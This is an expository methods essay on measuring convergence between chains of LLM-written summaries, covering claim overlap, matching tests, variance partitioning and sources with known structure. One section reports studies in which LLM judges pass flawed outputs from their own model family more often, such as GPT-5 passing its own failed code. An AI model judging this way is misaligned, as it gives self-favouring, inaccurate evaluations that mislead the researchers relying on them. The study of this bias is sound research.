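Suppose models A and B alternate in a chain of summaries that starts from a report on a flood, models C and D run another chain from the same report, and each chain ends with a summary of about 64 words. To find out whether the two pairs kept the same content, researchers need a measure that detects differences in facts but not in phrasing.

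Requiring identical wording is too strict, because even two runs of the same chain rarely end in the same words. Counting shared words is more lenient but can still miss similar meanings, since "three people died" and "the flood killed three" have only one word in common.

A common alternative is to compare *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used this measure to argue that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined many of the same answers. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, so the original threshold of 0.8 seemed demanding. But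 answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some convergence remained, since same-prompt pairs in the original paper scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. But two summaries of the same flood would score highly just because they share a subject, length and news style.

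Embeddings also often miss changed facts. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared 8,327 short texts with two variants each: a rewrite that kept every fact, and a near-copy that changed one, such as by replacing magnesium with beryllium. A small embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original 99.58 per cent of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But length can't explain an example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), where two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

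The same thing happens along a chain. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment with the article about libraries, the final texts kept only 34 per cent of the marked items but still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the source.

Retraining the embedding model only partly solves the problem. Adeola's retrained version scored the accurate rewrite higher 29 per cent of the time, but it became worse at assessing summaries, apparently because it penalised omissions. The correlation between its similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

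### Claims, questions and tasks

A more direct method compares the summaries claim by claim:

1. Split both summaries into single claims. "The river burst its banks on Tuesday and three people died" contains at least two.
2. For each claim in the first summary, check whether the second summary *entails* it, meaning that the claim must be true if the second summary is.
3. Do the same for the claims in the second summary.
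4. Combine the two counts into a measure of overlap.

Checking entailment in both directions shows when one summary is vaguer than the other. "The pumps at Mill Lane failed" entails "equipment failed", but not the reverse.

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the overlap between two summaries. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of claims in each summary, and let m be the average number of claims in one summary that the other supports. The overlap is m/(n₁ + n₂ − m). Suppose the first summary has eight claims, six of which the second supports, and the second has ten, seven of which the first supports. Then m is 6.5 and the overlap is 6.5/11.5, or about 0.57. Researchers should also report both counts of supported claims, because the average hides any difference between them.

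Dua and colleagues compared doctors' hospital discharge summaries with summaries that models wrote from the patients' earlier notes. They also checked every claim against those notes. This check would be useful in a chain experiment because it separates what came from the source from what the models added. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average overlap with the doctors' summaries was 0.255 for claims that the notes supported and 0.030 for the rest. The two scores were only weakly correlated. If the end states of unrelated pairs overlapped mainly in claims that the flood report didn't support, that would mean the models had added the same material.

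ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares embeddings of individual words. None of the three was a consistent substitute for either score. This shows that the measures differ, but it doesn't show that the claim scores are right, because a single model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced all the claim scores.

There is better evidence for the splitting step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. They found one factual error, three missing claims and 13 claims that made sense only in context. Such judgements are partly subjective. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators rated qualities such as clarity and completeness, and all three agreed between 74 and 93 per cent of the time.

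The comparison also depends on which tool splits the summaries into claims. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes four such tools, which produce claims of different sizes. One of them, VeriScore, discards opinions and hypothetical statements, so it would miss a shared conclusion that the town should have prepared better. Researchers should use the same tool for every text and decide beforehand whether to count opinions.

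Instead of extracting claims, researchers can have a model answer the same questions from each summary. They write the questions from the source before running any chains. The model sees one summary at a time and may answer "not stated". *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* generated questions from summaries by three different models and found that the questions were very similar, which suggests that the choice of model matters little for writing them.

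Raw agreement on the answers can overstate how similar two summaries are, because some matches occur by chance. Suppose two summaries each answer eight of twenty questions. If they match on whether an answer is present for sixteen of the questions, they agree 80 per cent of the time, but two random sets of eight would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, here 1 − 0.20/0.49, or 0.59.

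*Behavioral Analysis* measured claim-by-claim agreement between repeated summaries by the same model and found an alpha of about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for other documents. Different models can't be expected to agree much more closely than one model agrees with itself.

Questions miss anything that nobody thought to ask about, including invented content. Comparing claims avoids this problem. The model may also guess an answer from general knowledge, for example that heavy rain caused the flood. Using fictional events with unusual details reduces this risk.

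Finally, a second model can attempt a task, such as deciding which roads to close, using only the summary. Brach and Galke Poech tested their summaries with questions they had not used to improve the summaries. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 with the summaries and 0.76 with the full sources. A summary can't contain more information about its source than the source itself, so the score must partly reflect how easily a model can find the answer. Researchers should also run the task with no text, to see how well the model does without a summary.

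Two summaries with the same score may differ in content. If each leads to the right decision in seven of ten cases, they may share as few as four correct decisions. Researchers should therefore compare the individual decisions.

### Judges from a tested family

These methods usually rely on a language model to compare the texts, and that judge may belong to the same family as one of the models in the chains. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on whether outputs met certain criteria. Even when a program could check the criteria, many judges were more likely to overlook failures in their own outputs. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed code about twenty times as often as failed code from unrelated models, although such errors were rare, as 97 per cent of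 its verdicts on code were correct. Other judges showed little bias or were stricter with their own outputs.

Comparing end states with a judge from model A's family is likely to produce false matches. The judge might wrongly accept that A's summary supports a claim, which would make A seem to agree with every other model more closely than it does.

To measure the bias, researchers have to separate it from real differences between the texts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers from all four. The Yi judge gave Yi answers a support score of 0.497, where 0.5 means winning half of the comparisons, while the other judges gave the same answers only 0.421 on average. Yi's answers were weaker, so the Yi judge's near-even score hid its bias. When Awuni and colleagues compared judges on answers from the same family, all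 four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

The same correction can be applied to summaries by changing the judge while keeping the two end states fixed, then checking whether the verdict changes. *CAREBench* (2026) does this statistically, with a regression that includes the judge, the model that wrote the response and whether they share a family. It found modest leniency towards the judge's own family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared a Gemini judge with a Claude judge, using texts by GPT models as a neutral reference. The bias affected some traits but not others, so finding no bias on one measure doesn't show that the judge is unbiased on the rest.

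Hiding who wrote each text is unlikely to stop judges from favouring their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias. Researchers could rewrite all the summaries in a neutral style, but this might remove facts.

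The simplest remedy is a judge from a family that wrote none of the texts. If every suitable judge belongs to a tested family, a panel from several families can reduce the bias, though Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained. A second judge from the same family is a weaker safeguard. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading cues in prompts, such as a claim that most people favoured one answer, lowered accuracy, and a check by a model from the judge's own family recovered only part of the loss.

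Judges should also check one claim at a time rather than choose which of two summaries better matches a third. Pombal and colleagues found the strongest bias in pairwise choices, and in Awuni and colleagues' experiment 55.4 per cent of these choices reversed when the two texts swapped places. People should check a sample of the verdicts, with enough examples from each combination of judge and writer to reveal a difference.

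### The matching test

The *matching test* checks whether an end state depends on its particular source, which a high overlap doesn't show. Researchers run both pairs of models on 50 sources, take one end state from A and B, and try to pick out the end state that C and D produced from the same source. A person or an unrelated model can make the choice, or a program can pick the text with the greatest overlap in claims. A random choice is right 2 per cent of the time.

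With one trial for each source, guessing gives one correct match on average. If the guesses are independent, the probability of four or more correct matches is about 1.8 per cent. If they are not, researchers can shuffle the source labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give at least as many correct matches as the original labels.

The sources need to be very similar and on the same topic. If one report is about a flood, another about an election and a third about a football match, the topic alone is enough to match a summary to its source, even if a model misses changed facts. Adeola's original embedding model retrieved nearest neighbours from the right source 98.8 per cent of the time in a collection of texts rewritten in different styles, but it nearly always failed to penalise a changed fact.

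For example, the 50 reports could describe the same fictional flood but combine five possible causes, five death tolls and two decisions by the council. The expected accuracy then depends on which of these facts survive in both end states:

| Facts that survive in both end states | Candidates that still fit | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2% |
| Decision | 25 | 4% |
| Cause | 10 | 10% |
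| Cause and death toll | 2 | 50% |
| All three | 1 | 100% |

Everything else in the reports should stay the same. If each flood happened in a different town, the town's name alone would be enough to match the end states. This is a realistic risk, because the city's name survived in every chain in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays. The facts that vary should also differ in importance, since any sensible summariser might drop them all if they were all trivial.

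A test that uses near-twins can miss an abstraction that two chains share. If both chains keep only the fact that there was a flood, they will score 2 per cent, even though the flood is the best candidate for a natural abstraction in the report. Researchers can include several sets of near-twins, such as one about floods and another about fires, and test within and between the sets separately.

### Splitting the variation

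The matching test shows whether two pairs preserve information that identifies the source, but not how much of the difference between end states comes from the source and how much from the models or from chance. For that, researchers need to run every source several times with every pair. They can then split the total variation into four parts:

- **Source.** End states differ because they began with different reports.
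- **Model.** They differ because different models ran the chain. In an alternating chain, this means the pair.
- **Interaction.** The effect of the source depends on which models ran the chain.
- **Repetition.** They differ even though the source and the models were the same.

Ordinary analysis of variance measures how far each number lies from an average. Texts have no obvious average, but *permutational analysis of variance* (PERMANOVA) can calculate a sum of squares from the distances between them alone. It uses the fact that, for n points, the sum of the squared distances from their average equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by n. The method follows a 2001 paper by Anderson.

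Take two near-twin sources, two pairs of models (P and Q) and two runs of each combination, which gives eight end states. Let the squared distance between two texts be the number of facts that appear in one but not the other. Suppose the averages are:

- 2 facts between two runs with the same source and pair;
- 3 between texts with the same source but different pairs;
- 9 between texts with different sources but the same pair;
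- 10 when both differ.

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Total.** Among the 28 possible comparisons, 4 involve the same source and pair, and each of the other kinds has 8. The total is (4 × 2 + 8 × 3 + 8 × 9 + 8 × 10)/8 = 23.
2. **Source.** The four texts from one source give (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/4 = 4. Both sources together give 8, which is the variation that remains when the source is fixed. The source therefore accounts for 23 − 8 = 15.
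3. **Model.** The four texts from one pair give (2 × 2 + 4 × 9)/4 = 10, so both pairs give 20. The model accounts for 23 − 20 = 3.
4. **Repetition.** The two runs of each combination give 2/2 = 1, so the four combinations give 4.
5. **Interaction.** The remainder is 23 − 15 − 3 − 4 = 1.

The source therefore accounts for 65 per cent of the variation. The table compares this result with two other invented ones.

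| | Mostly source | Mostly repetition | Large interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average number of differing facts** | | | |
| Same source, same pair | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Same source, different pair | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Different source, same pair | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Different source, different pair | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| **Share of variation** | | | |
| Source | 65% | 19% | 5% |
| Model | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Interaction | 4% | 14% | 71% |
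| Repetition | 17% | 54% | 19% |

When most of the variation comes from the source report, knowing that report is enough to largely predict which facts remain, whichever pair of models ran the chain.

When most of the difference between end states is variation between repeated runs of the same chain, a single run reveals little about the source or the models. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compared ten reports that one system wrote in response to the same prompt. The median pair shared only 12 per cent of the people, organisations and other entities that either report named. That system could draw on different web pages each time, so summaries of a fixed text should vary less.

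In the example with a large interaction, seven details appear in both flood reports. Pair P keeps them only for the first flood, and pair Q keeps them only for the second. The interaction arises because both pairs distinguish the two reports, but in different ways. An interaction can also arise when the pairs make the same distinction but express it differently.

A small share may be due to chance, because random variation contributes to every part. In the example dominated by repetition, the source accounts for 7 of the total of 37, but chance alone would give it about 5. Researchers correct for this by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, which is 1 for the source and 4 for repetition. The ratio of the two results, called F, is 7/1 divided by 20/4, or 1.4, in this example and 15 in the example dominated by the source.

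To test whether F could be this large by chance, researchers shuffle the source labels within each pair and recalculate F many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which F is at least as large as in the real data. Eight texts are too few. Their labels can be arranged in only 36 ways, and swapping every label gives the same F, so the p-value can't fall below 2/36, or 5.6 per cent. Fifty sources, four pairs and ten runs of each would be far better, but would need 2,000 chains and, at twenty steps each, 40,000 summaries.

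Researchers already use this method on model outputs. *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* (2025) tested whether answers to the same question differed between languages, and *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) split the variation in responses among five components of a prompt. The first paper used distances between embeddings, but for end states, distances based on claims or answers would be safer, because a split based on embeddings would mostly reflect differences in topic and style.

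No known study has published such a split for chains run by different models. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested the effect of the source within one model, in an experiment on how confident ten texts about sweeteners sounded. Their F of 18.05 for ten sources and 1,000 chains implies that the source accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in the final scores. The effect was statistically clear, but most of the variation was between repeated chains from the same source.

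### Comparing how models group the sources

A large interaction can mean either that two pairs draw different distinctions or that they draw the same ones in different words. To find out which, researchers can group the sources by how similar their end states are, first using only the end states from P and then only those from Q, and compare the two groupings. They never compare a text from P with a text from Q, so differences in wording, or even in language, don't affect the result.

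The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of sources that are together in both groupings, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E).

S is the number of pairs of sources that both groupings put in the same group. M is the average of the two groupings' own counts of pairs put in the same group, and E is the value of S expected if the groups kept their sizes but had random members. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical and close to 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

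Suppose there are eight floods. P puts floods 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in another. Q differs only in putting flood 4 in the second group. P puts 12 pairs of floods together, Q puts 13 together, and 9 pairs are together in both. There are 28 possible pairs, so E = 12 × 13/28, or about 5.6, while M is 12.5. The index is (9 − 5.6)/(12.5 − 5.6), or about 0.49. Without the correction, agreement would be 75 per cent, which includes the pairs that both groupings keep apart.

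The result depends on how researchers form the groups. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to metaphors on twelve topics. One produced between 22 and 41 clusters per topic, another between 6 and 17, and the third between 4 and 23. Researchers should therefore calculate the index for several numbers of groups, using the same method for both pairs. They should also split each pair's runs in half and compare the groupings from the two halves. If the index between the two halves of P's runs is only 0.6, an index of 0.5 between P and Q is close to the highest they could expect.

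An index of 1 is uninformative if the groupings are trivial, with all the sources in one group or each in its own. Near-twins are as important here as in the matching test, because any two competent models will separate sources about floods from those about elections.

### The one-step baseline

Different models may agree closely before any chain begins. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out in the same documents. In the median document, each model and reader chose 14 of 70 sentences. Two models shared 8.7 of their choices and two readers shared 4.1, while two random selections would share 2.8.

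Much of this overlap comes from sentence position, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe subtracted the overlap expected from sentences of similar length in similar places. After this correction, agreement between models rose with their capability, from 1.4 to 4.4 times the agreement between readers. Picking sentences differs from writing a summary, but strong models may agree without twenty steps.

Every measure therefore needs a baseline of one-step summaries. Each of the four models summarises each source once, and researchers compare A and B's summaries with C and D's. These summaries should match the end states in actual length, not just in length limit. The model versions, sources, number of runs and judge should be the same as for the chains.

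If the average overlap is 0.50 for both one-step summaries and end states, the chains have added no evidence of agreement. If overlap rises to 0.65 and accuracy on the matching test stays at 60 per cent, the chains have removed content on which the models differed while keeping facts that identify the source. If accuracy instead drops from 60 to 10 per cent, the end states probably agree more because they have become generic. An end-state overlap below 0.50 would mean that the chains had made the models' summaries less alike.

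Researchers can calculate the change for each source report and then average the results. To estimate the uncertainty, they should resample whole reports rather than individual texts, because all the summaries of one report share its peculiarities. A thousand chains from five reports provide only five independent tests of whether the result holds for other reports.

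## Separating structure in the source from habits the models share

Strong models already agree closely after a single summary, and a chain may only preserve that agreement. The agreement could come from the source, because it determines what is worth keeping, or from summarising habits that the models share. The models learned from overlapping collections of human text, which include many headlines, abstracts and news stories. Developers also train some models on other models' answers and tune most of them to please similar users.

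If four models have all learned to report the place, the deaths and the damage, chains run by two unrelated pairs of them will end with the same facts about a flood. The matching test can't rule this out, because models that all keep those kinds of fact will still write a different summary for each flood.

The habits may have a basis in the world. Newspapers may name the place because it helps readers predict many other facts, such as which roads are closed. If so, convention and structure favour the same facts, and no experiment on ordinary news reports can separate them. Researchers need sources in which convention and structure favour different facts, or models that never learned the convention.

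### Sources with a known latent

Nobody knows for certain what the natural latent of a real flood report is, or whether it has one. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the report with a program. Suppose the program picks one of eight equally likely river heights, spaced 20 centimetres apart. It then produces forty gauge readings by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to that height, and puts ten readings in each of four paragraphs.

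The height is then a natural latent over the paragraphs. Mediation holds exactly because the errors are independent once the height is known. Redundancy very nearly holds because averaging the ten readings in any one paragraph identifies the right height 99.9 per cent of the time. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on uncertainty, less than 0.02 of the original 3 bits remain unknown. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that any other variable that makes the paragraphs independent must determine the height to within 0.04 bits. Grouping the readings matters because a single reading identifies the right height only 72 per cent of the time.

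Researchers can now check each end state against a known answer. A summary that gives the river's height as about 2.4 metres has kept the latent. A news story might give only the highest of the forty readings, which would almost always mislead the reader. That reading is on average about 22 centimetres too high, more than one step on the scale.

However, models could also have learned the habit of reporting averages from people. With a known latent, researchers can tell whether a chain kept the right quantity, but not why.

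### Crossing redundancy with convention

In the library article that Ghafouri and Ferrara sent through Gemini, the city's name survived every run even though it appears only once. Nearly all the other items they tracked also appear only once, so the kind of fact probably affects whether it survives. The article has too few redundant items to show how much redundancy would have helped.

A two-by-two design varies both factors: whether a fact can be recovered from many parts of the text, and whether it is the kind of fact that summaries conventionally keep. This invented report contains one fact for each combination:

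> Three people died on Monday night when the gates of Sarn dam opened and flooded the valley. Grey silt covers the high street.
>
> At the school, the caretaker found grey mud up to the window sills. No rain had fallen, and the water arrived an hour after the dam's siren.
>
> Farmers lost forty sheep to the water released from the dam. Their fences are caked in grey.
>
> Ines Vole, the mayor's deputy, said crews would scrape the grey crust off the bridge while engineers repaired the dam gates that caused the flood.

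A program decides each of the four facts by a separate coin toss. The water came from the dam or from heavy rain, the silt was grey or red, either three or eight people died, and the deputy was Ines Vole or Tomas Reed. This gives sixteen versions. Every paragraph reveals the cause and the colour, while only one gives the number of deaths and only one names the deputy. The cause and the colour together are therefore a natural latent over the paragraphs.

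The colour of the silt is a deliberately odd choice, because few news summaries would mention it. But it is just as redundant as Wentworth and Lorell's example, the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of a photograph reveals.

| Fact | Paragraphs that reveal it | Conventional in summaries | If only redundancy matters | If only shared habits matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the flood | Four | Yes | Kept | Kept |
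| Colour of the silt | Four | No | Kept | Dropped |
| Number of deaths | One | Yes | Dropped | Kept |
| Deputy's name | One | No | Dropped | Dropped |

Both accounts predict that the cause survives and the deputy's name disappears, so only the colour and the deaths can distinguish them. Both factors probably have some effect. Suppose the cause survives in 98 per cent of end states, the deaths in 90, the colour in 30 and the deputy's name in 2. Redundancy then raises survival by 8 points for conventional facts and 28 for unconventional ones, an average of 18. Convention raises it by 68 points for redundant facts and 88 for the others, an average of 78. The 8-point gain may be small partly because a fact that already survives 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 points.

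To measure survival, researchers can ask a judge to infer each original value from the end state. Because each value came from a coin toss, a judge with no information will be right half the time. If a fact survives in 60 per cent of end states and the judge guesses for the rest, it will be right 80 per cent of the time. The test also detects a model that calls the silt grey in every summary, because the judge would then do no better than chance.

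One text isn't enough, because each combination contains a different fact. The colour could outlast the deputy's name only because it is shorter. Other versions should therefore mention the deaths in every paragraph and the colour only once. Researchers also need to separate redundancy from repetition. One version could use "grey" four times in the first paragraph and nowhere else. It would repeat the colour just as often, but the other three paragraphs would no longer reveal it.

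Researchers should decide which facts are conventional before running the chains, for instance by counting how often people mention each kind of fact when summarising real flood reports. If they instead called a fact conventional because the models kept it, the explanation that models keep facts out of shared habit would be true by definition.

### Scrambled texts and invented worlds

Two kinds of scrambling provide further controls. One changes only the order of the paragraphs. In the example, the deaths come first, as they often do in the news, and the summaries may keep them because models favour opening sentences. Reordering the paragraphs leaves every fact and its redundancy intact, so any change in how often a fact survives the chain is an effect of position.

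The other scrambled source combines paragraphs from different versions. One paragraph might blame the dam and describe grey silt, while the next blames heavy rain and describes red silt. The vocabulary, length and kinds of fact hardly change, but the paragraphs no longer share a cause or a colour. A summariser that relies on this shared structure should report the conflict or stop naming a single cause. If unrelated pairs of models keep naming the same cause, even when researchers change the order, their agreement can't come from a latent that the scrambling removed.

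A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could object that redundancy within the text is the wrong test. The number of deaths may appear only once in a report, but it affects funerals, inquiries and insurance claims, so someone could recover it from many other sources. Likewise, a visitor could learn the name Riverside from almost any sign in the city. On this view, a summariser that keeps these details is responding to structure in the world beyond the text.

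Researchers can respond to this objection by inventing the world as well as the text. In an invented country, for example, people who drown might wake up unharmed the next morning, while the colour of the silt left by a flood determines which crops will grow, which roads stay open and where people move. Each model would first read several reports that show these patterns without stating them as rules. It would then summarise a report on a new flood, without knowing that the researchers had held back a later account of the same flood. Since the silt's colour would help predict the later account and the deaths would not, a model that kept the deaths and dropped the colour would be following a habit from our world.

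The weakness of invented worlds is that a model may fail to learn the new patterns from a few reports, so researchers should ask it to predict the consequences of a new flood before they interpret what its summary leaves out. In a chain, every model would need to read the same background reports, so researchers would have to add them to the fixed instruction.

### Summaries of invented languages

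Researchers have already tried a one-step version of this approach with 48 invented languages, whose grammar they knew because they had built it from features of real languages. Each language had some common rules, such as a plural ending, and some rarer exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 saw a glossary and 100 translated phrases from each language, then wrote a short summary of the grammar. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, used the glossary and the summary to translate 40 new phrases.

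With the best summary, which Opus wrote in at most 150 tokens, Gemma translated 43 per cent of the phrases correctly. This was within the margin of error of the 40 per cent it managed with all 100 examples and no summary. Sonnet's best summary helped only about as much as 15 examples, although Sonnet itself could translate 93 per cent of the phrases. Using a structure and passing it on are evidently different skills, so a chain may lose a latent that every model in it understands.

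Summaries that Opus had written for a different language helped Gemma no more than the glossary alone. If the improvement from summaries for the right language had come from general advice about translation, summaries for the wrong language should have helped too.

Because the researchers knew the grammar, they could also see what a model wrote when it misread the evidence. One language used object-subject-verb order. Opus got this right, Sonnet put the verb before the subject, and Haiku gave subject-verb-object, which is the English order. A single example can't show that Haiku fell back on a habit, but if models from several families made mistakes that leaned toward English across many languages, a shared habit would be the natural explanation.

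The researchers also changed the word order in some of the examples, much like the scrambled flood reports. When half the examples had the wrong order, Opus often stopped stating a fixed order, while Sonnet continued to state one. A scrambled source may therefore affect models differently, and a confident statement in a summary doesn't necessarily reflect consistent evidence.

When the limit fell below 150 tokens, all three models dropped some rules. Opus was best at choosing the redundant rules, meaning those that applied to many examples. However, the models were asked to help a weaker model translate, and common rules are also the most useful for that, so the result doesn't separate redundancy from usefulness. All the summaries came from a single step and a single model family, so the experiment provides no evidence of convergence between families. It does show that researchers can build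 sources with known structure and measure how much of that structure a summary preserves.

### How similar the models already are

Several studies have measured how similar different models' outputs are before any chain begins. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. The paper suggests that shared data sources, or training on text from other models, could explain the overlap, but it doesn't test either explanation.

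It also took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number needs a baseline. It would be 1 if the models' answers never overlapped, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. Eight lies between the two, so the models' answers overlap a good deal but the models remain distinguishable.

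When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, but nobody measured how similar people's answers would be. People have used that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have become repetitive, or they may be reproducing human usage accurately. Likewise, if every chain of summaries keeps the death toll, researchers need to know how often people would keep it.

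Errors provide a cleaner test than open-ended answers, because correctness can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the questions both models got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

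| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |

Having the same developer raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 more on Hugging Face, the only one of the two where this could be checked. These effects are small next to the gap between actual agreement and the agreement expected by chance, so using models from different families removes only some of what they have in common.

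More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The most capable models, which write the best summaries, may therefore be the least independent of one another.

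Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can mislead people as well as models, and the study didn't compare the two. Still, a similar measure would be useful in chains. Suppose a report attributes a flood to one of five possible causes, and two chains both end with a wrong one. If each chain is equally likely to end with any of the four wrong causes, independently of the other, they will match a quarter of the time. A much higher rate would point to a shared habit or to something misleading in the report. Researchers could distinguish these by giving people the same report.

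### Convergence inside the models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence that modern networks largely use the same internal concepts.

The main measure works as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
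2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly.
3. For its caption, find the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly.
4. Count how many of the ten neighbours match, and average the proportion over all the pictures. Chance would give about 0.01.

Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity just because they are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly permuted data, much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts this distinction and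 investigates why agreement about neighbours persists when global similarity weakens.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse, covering broad categories but not the details within them. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a picture of a car may just be the other vehicles. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable. Given many cars to choose from, the vision model tends to find one in the same pose and the language model one of the same make.

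For summary chains, this suggests that very different models might all identify a report as being about a flood but differ in which details they treat as important. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how networks' representations could converge to it.

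In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the best match between a vision model and a language model on the Wikipedia pictures scored 0.143, while two language models scored around 0.5. With cleaner or more detailed captions, the vision-language score rose above 0.3 but stayed well below the score for two language models. Some of the gap may reflect shared habits of language, but the two language models also read exactly the same captions, while a vision model sees a picture that contains information missing from the captions.

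Herbst and colleagues also had a language model shorten detailed captions to as little as a tenth of their length, which lowered the agreement between vision and language. Agreement might have been expected to rise if summarising removed mainly the details that text and pictures don't share. The drop isn't strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because very short captions also make it harder to tell similar pictures apart.

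### Ranking the remedies

Experimenters can replace some of the usual models with people or with different types of model. The table ranks these replacements by how much of the models' shared background they remove.

| Remedy, from weakest to strongest | What it removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Shared tuning for users | Human text and other models' output |
| Different languages | Some local conventions | Translated text and international conventions |
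| Human chains | Training and tuning as a model | Human conventions that the models learned |
| Separate corpora or periods | Shared documents and, in old texts, all model output | Features common to all human writing |
| Non-text models | Written conventions | Human choices about what to record |

A *base model* has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. If base models from different families keep the same facts as their tuned versions, tuning probably isn't responsible for the agreement. If the agreement appears only after tuning, a shared habit becomes more likely. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Kim and colleagues cite research that found too little variety in a single model's outputs, and even less in those of models tuned on human feedback. But base models often fail to follow instructions. To get a summary from one, researchers might have to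 put "Summary" after the text, which would lead the model to imitate summaries it has seen online.

Running chains in Finnish or Swahili would test whether the end states depend on English phrasing. The test is weak if the same multilingual models write the summaries, because they may apply habits learned from English to every language. Using models trained mainly on one language would make the test stronger, although their training data may still include translated news and international press releases.

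Training models on separate collections of text is more expensive but much more informative. Researchers could train one model only on texts written before 1900 and another only on recent texts in an unrelated language. The older texts would contain no press releases about modern disasters and no output from other models. But smaller collections usually produce weaker models, and a weak model may drop a fact because of poor reading comprehension. Researchers should check that each model can answer questions about a report before they study how the model summarises it.

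Models that never learned from text provide the strongest test, but they can't join a chain of written summaries, so researchers would have to give them and the chains different data from the same source. The program that chose a river height could produce both a written report and forty raw gauge readings. A network that has never seen text could then compress the readings into a few numbers and reconstruct the readings from those numbers. If the height can be recovered from both the compressed numbers and the chains' end states, writing conventions can't explain why the network kept it.

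Vision models allow a richer comparison, provided they didn't learn from captions, but people still decide what to photograph. Hintze attributed much of the image chains' convergence on lighthouses and grand interiors to those choices. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a program to draw scenes in which the important quantity is one that photographers have no reason to emphasise.

### Human chains

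Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran similar chains with people. Each person read a story and reproduced it from memory, and the next person read that version. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite him among researchers who found that retelling makes content simpler and more uniform. They also cite research that found that claims lose their expressions of doubt and their attribution, while emotional content tends to spread more easily.

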